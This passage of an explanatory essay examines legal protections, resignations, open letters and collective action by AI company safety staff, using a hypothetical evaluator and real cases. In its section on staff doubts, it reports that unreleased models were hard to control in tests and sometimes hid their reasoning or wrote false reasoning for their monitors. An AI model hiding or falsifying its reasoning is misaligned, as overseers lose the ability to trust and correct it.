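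The Illinois Whistleblower Act is similar, but since January 2025 it has required only that an employee believe in good faith that her employer's conduct is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger. This is the easiest of the standards to meet with little evidence, but she must still believe that there is a danger, not just that the tests were too short to tell.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, staff could take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also cover people whom SB 53 may leave out, such as contractors and former employees.

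According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the proposed federal protections cover security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. The last category fits Ruth's case best. She can argue that the failed test revealed a danger and that launching without the other seven tests was not an appropriate response. Her argument would have been much weaker if all five tests that were run had passed.

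Senator Grassley argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill was a response to the severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage AI staff from going to the government. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to Grassley's office. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

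Congress could also weaken existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is unclear whether SB 53's rules on retaliation would survive. The bill is less likely to affect general employment laws such as section 740, because they don't regulate how developers build models.

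Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so the two proposals need not conflict. A federal law that replaced SB 53 could include equal or better protection for staff. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, but it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Until Congress acts, an evaluator's protection for the same complaint may depend on whether she works in San Francisco, New York or Chicago.

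## Resignation, collective action and public warning

An evaluator with weak legal protection can still resign or find colleagues who will object with her. Doing both is hard because after she resigns, she can't join later objections from inside the company.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who is unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that leads people to stay and complain when leaving would be easier.

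Being able to leave can strengthen a safety employee's objection. An executive has more reason to listen to her if she could join a rival next month and the company would need half a year to replace her. But this helps her only if he believes she might leave and wants to keep her. He may doubt that she would give up $2m in unvested shares, or he may not mind losing her because he thinks the safety team slows him down.

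A threat to resign works better when many people make it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). The staff were defending their chief executive and the value of their own shares, so the episode shows that employees can help overturn a board's decision, but not that they would do so over safety.

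Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. He had studied the Nigerian railways, where service stayed poor after the most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of fighting to improve it.

The same could happen to Ruth's team. Suppose she will object to a launch even if nobody else does, a second evaluator will object once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. Then all ten object. But if Ruth resigns the week before, nobody objects, because the second evaluator is waiting for someone else to start. The other nine evaluators' views haven't changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978 to explain why two almost identical crowds can behave very differently.

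The resignations of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, may have contributed to further departures after May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by that August. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, later resigned and cited a change in workplace culture since many pivotal staff had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. But John Schulman, a co-founder and one of the eight, said a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

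Several of them continued their work elsewhere. The signatory list of a July 2026 staff letter, copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows Leike and two of the eight at Anthropic. Their exits may therefore have weakened safety work at OpenAI but not across the industry.

### Whether to stay or leave

The usual argument for staying is that a safety employee can prevent more harm inside the company than outside it. How much more depends on who would replace her. If Ruth catches 60% of the serious faults in her company's models and her successor would catch 50%, her staying raises the share caught by 10 percentage points. If the company would leave the post empty, or fill it with someone who approves everything, her staying raises the share by the full 60 points.

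Replacement matters differently for people who make models more capable. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. If Anthropic could soon replace him, his resignation would hardly slow the company down, but it would not remove a safeguard either. In posts that Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon argued that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought this was an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and that researchers should not use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down.

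Staying also makes sense only if Ruth has some influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could then discount them. Ruth can check whether this has happened to her by listing the decisions she changed in the past year. If there were none, she needs a reason to think next year will be different, such as a new manager or the power to delay a launch.

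Someone who resigns to avoid complicity doesn't need to believe that leaving will prevent anything. Leaving ends her contribution to the next launch, but it doesn't correct a false statement she has already signed. Hirschman pointed out that people who leave an organisation may still have to live with what it produces. If Coxon is right about the danger, he is as exposed to it now as he was at Anthropic.

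A quiet resignation therefore achieves the least, because the company loses a critic and nobody learns why. Ruth might do better to decide in advance what would make her leave, such as a second launch despite a written objection, and tell her manager. He could then try to keep her by changing something.

### Five resignations compared

| Who left | What they had tried inside | Main public complaint | What followed |
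|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, May 2024 | A long disagreement with leaders over priorities | Products came before safety | OpenAI dissolved his team |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, February 2026 | Not reported | People struggle to act on their values, in a world facing several crises | No reported change |
| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist at OpenAI, February 2026 | Not reported | Adverts in ChatGPT | No reported change |
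| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | Signed a staff letter to the US government | Companies are racing to superintelligence | Colleagues at several companies spoke publicly |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead at OpenAI, October 2026 | Helped write the safety framework and oversaw 12 launch reports | Launches come too fast for the care they need | OpenAI listed the safety measures it was taking |

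Leike and Robinson came closest to saying that safety work was underresourced. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time", and his team had not received the computing power the company promised it (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done (Fast Company Middle East, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*). He ended his posts by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

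Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, argued in The Atlantic that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this practice makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

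He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He acknowledged the case for staying to change the culture, but thought it nearly impossible because the company moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

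OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it had to. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which supports the claim. But Robinson complained that OpenAI waits for problems to appear, and pausing after a failure is consistent with that. His diagnosis is hard to test, since almost any incident can count as evidence of a bad culture. It would be more convincing if he named a launch his team had too little time for, but press accounts of the essay don't mention one.

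Hitzig objected to OpenAI's business model, arguing in the New York Times that ChatGPT's users had trusted it with unusually candid information and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI said it would label the adverts and that they wouldn't influence the answers. This promise can address concerns about the current product, but not her concern that the company might later break it.

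Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma's letter warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say specifically why he was leaving. Tech Brew doubted that AI would be slowed by employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". That description is unkind, but Sharma's letter doesn't make clear what he wanted Anthropic to do.

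Coxon was not safety staff and objected to the race itself. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

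A company can resolve a complaint about resources by providing more time or staff, or by making the launch smaller. Those changes wouldn't resolve Coxon's objection, because he would still find the race unacceptable after seven more tests. Staff who have both kinds of objection should raise them separately when they write to a manager. If Ruth includes her fear of extinction in the memo about file deletions, Harris may treat her complaint about the 2,250 missing test runs as part of a campaign against AI.

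### Speaking after being paid

Critics often point out that departing staff speak up once their money is safe. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* makes this complaint about most people who raise alarms, and says that researchers who left Google had worked there for years and sold their stock first. Mills wrote only that the researchers' stock had presumably vested.

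Coxon was an exception at Anthropic. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, and makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising how powerful Anthropic's models are. But people can also give up money for mistaken beliefs, so it isn't evidence that he was right about the risk.

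The criticism is fairest when someone stayed silent about a specific danger while waiting for shares to vest, since customers were exposed in the meantime. It is weaker against people who objected internally throughout, as Leike says he did. Waiting for shares to vest did not protect OpenAI's staff from the exit agreements the company used until 2024. Former employees who still own shares also lose money if their criticism lowers the share price.

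Robinson said he had hired a public relations firm, and that the decision to speak out was his alone. The firm may have affected how many people read the essay, but readers can judge its argument about iterative deployment without knowing who promoted it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

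The letter had 1,134 signatures on launch day and 1,224 by the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a rough estimate of the share of each company's workforce that had signed by the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

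| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Signing together probably lowers the risk to each person. If a company dismissed three signatories at random, each would have a 10% chance of losing their job in a group of 30 and a 0.3% chance in a group of 1,000. Companies don't pick at random, though, and the organisers remain at risk however many people sign. The letter appeared with more than a thousand signatures, so nobody had to be the first to sign in public.

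Of the launch-day signatures, 267 (24%) were anonymous. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signatories, and The Hill reported that six of them (46%) withheld their names. The lower share of anonymous signatures in the later letter fits the idea that people are bolder in larger groups, but the two letters asked for different things. "Right to Warn" criticised the companies' own confidentiality agreements, while the later letter asked the government for something the signatories' bosses supported. It is more surprising that almost a quarter still hid their names when two of the companies had endorsed the text. They may have feared online abuse, or a future employer, more than their current one.

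When many colleagues sign, others can also feel pressure to conform. Once the chief executive has signed, a missing name might look like disagreement. The low shares of employees who signed suggest that this pressure was weak across the companies as a whole. At Anthropic, nine in ten did not sign. The pressure may have been stronger in small safety teams, where colleagues could easily see who was missing.

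Conformity is easier to see in the letter's wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, went through the letter clause by clause and complained that it was "softpedaling". He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. thezvi, who supported the letter, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

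Comments that some signatories left beside their names show the range of views among them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought there should be a plan for it. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, and the company's head of safety both signed. The letter is good evidence that all 1,224 signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, but not that they all wanted a slowdown to happen.

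### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Coxon's resignation led some staff to organise more permanently. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, a dozen employees described how people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta used office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do. Six of the employees said some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

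That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. It aims to win stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people deciding whether to leave to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Hirschman made the same argument, that the possibility of leaving is most useful before anyone leaves.

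Unlike a letter, a coalition could keep track of a company's promises, ask about them every few months, and organise support for the one evaluator who refuses to sign. It could also collect names in confidence and release them only when, say, 50 people had agreed, so nobody would have to go first. The public reports don't include the coalition's membership or show whether it has tried any of this, so its influence is unknown.

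The legal position of staff who object jointly would depend partly on what they ask for. American labour law protects employees, though not supervisors, who act together to improve their pay or working conditions. A joint complaint that a team can't do four weeks of tests in one is at least partly about working conditions, so it would fit under that protection more easily than a joint demand to stop training new models.

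Executives at rival companies might break competition law if they privately agreed to slow down, and two people told the New York Times that the companies feared this. Staff who want all the companies to pause may therefore need the government's help, which is one reason to address a letter to Washington.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for their monitors. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

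Part of the sources' complaint is about evidence, since running more of the same tests won't clear a model that writes a cover story for its monitors. But their fear that executives would choose profit over safety is a prediction about decisions nobody has made yet. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

Mills had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely that one or two disgruntled people invented the debate, but that doesn't show how many colleagues agree. According to LinkedIn figures from July, Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees, so 30 sources would be 0.2% of them, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. People who are worried are also more likely to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of the staff who had tested the models would answer the question much better, and either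 company could run one in a week.

### What the warnings changed

What a company does after its staff object publicly may have other causes. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on a Tuesday, and the next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach about a week before the letter. The breach could explain both Altman's remark and many of the signatures, without either having caused the other. It is also enough to explain the training pause OpenAI announced in August.

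It is also hard to tell who influenced whom in September. Coxon resigned on the 8th, Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published a long essay on the 12th calling for a slower pace. Amodei had already signed the July letter and could have been planning the essay for weeks. But staff at several companies were pressing their executives during those days, which may have affected when he published it or how far he went. Leaders also influence staff, who find it safer to call for caution once the chief executive has done so.

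Coxon's resignation most clearly affected other employees, because some of them mentioned him. Hubinger's post began by agreeing with him, and workers in an Anthropic group chat wrote that he had taken their private conversation public. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also spoke out that week. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so Coxon may have led people who were already willing to speak to do so sooner and more bluntly, without persuading anyone new.

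A warning deserves more credit for a change that matches what it called for and wasn't already under way. The July letter deserves less credit for the White House accord, because it called for international tools to control the pace of development and the companies promised to police themselves. Robinson's essay called for methods from nuclear power and aviation. In November OpenAI required safety cases, which come from such industries, but it had published its proposal for them in September, while he still worked there. If he helped to shape that proposal, he may have achieved more by doing so than by resigning.
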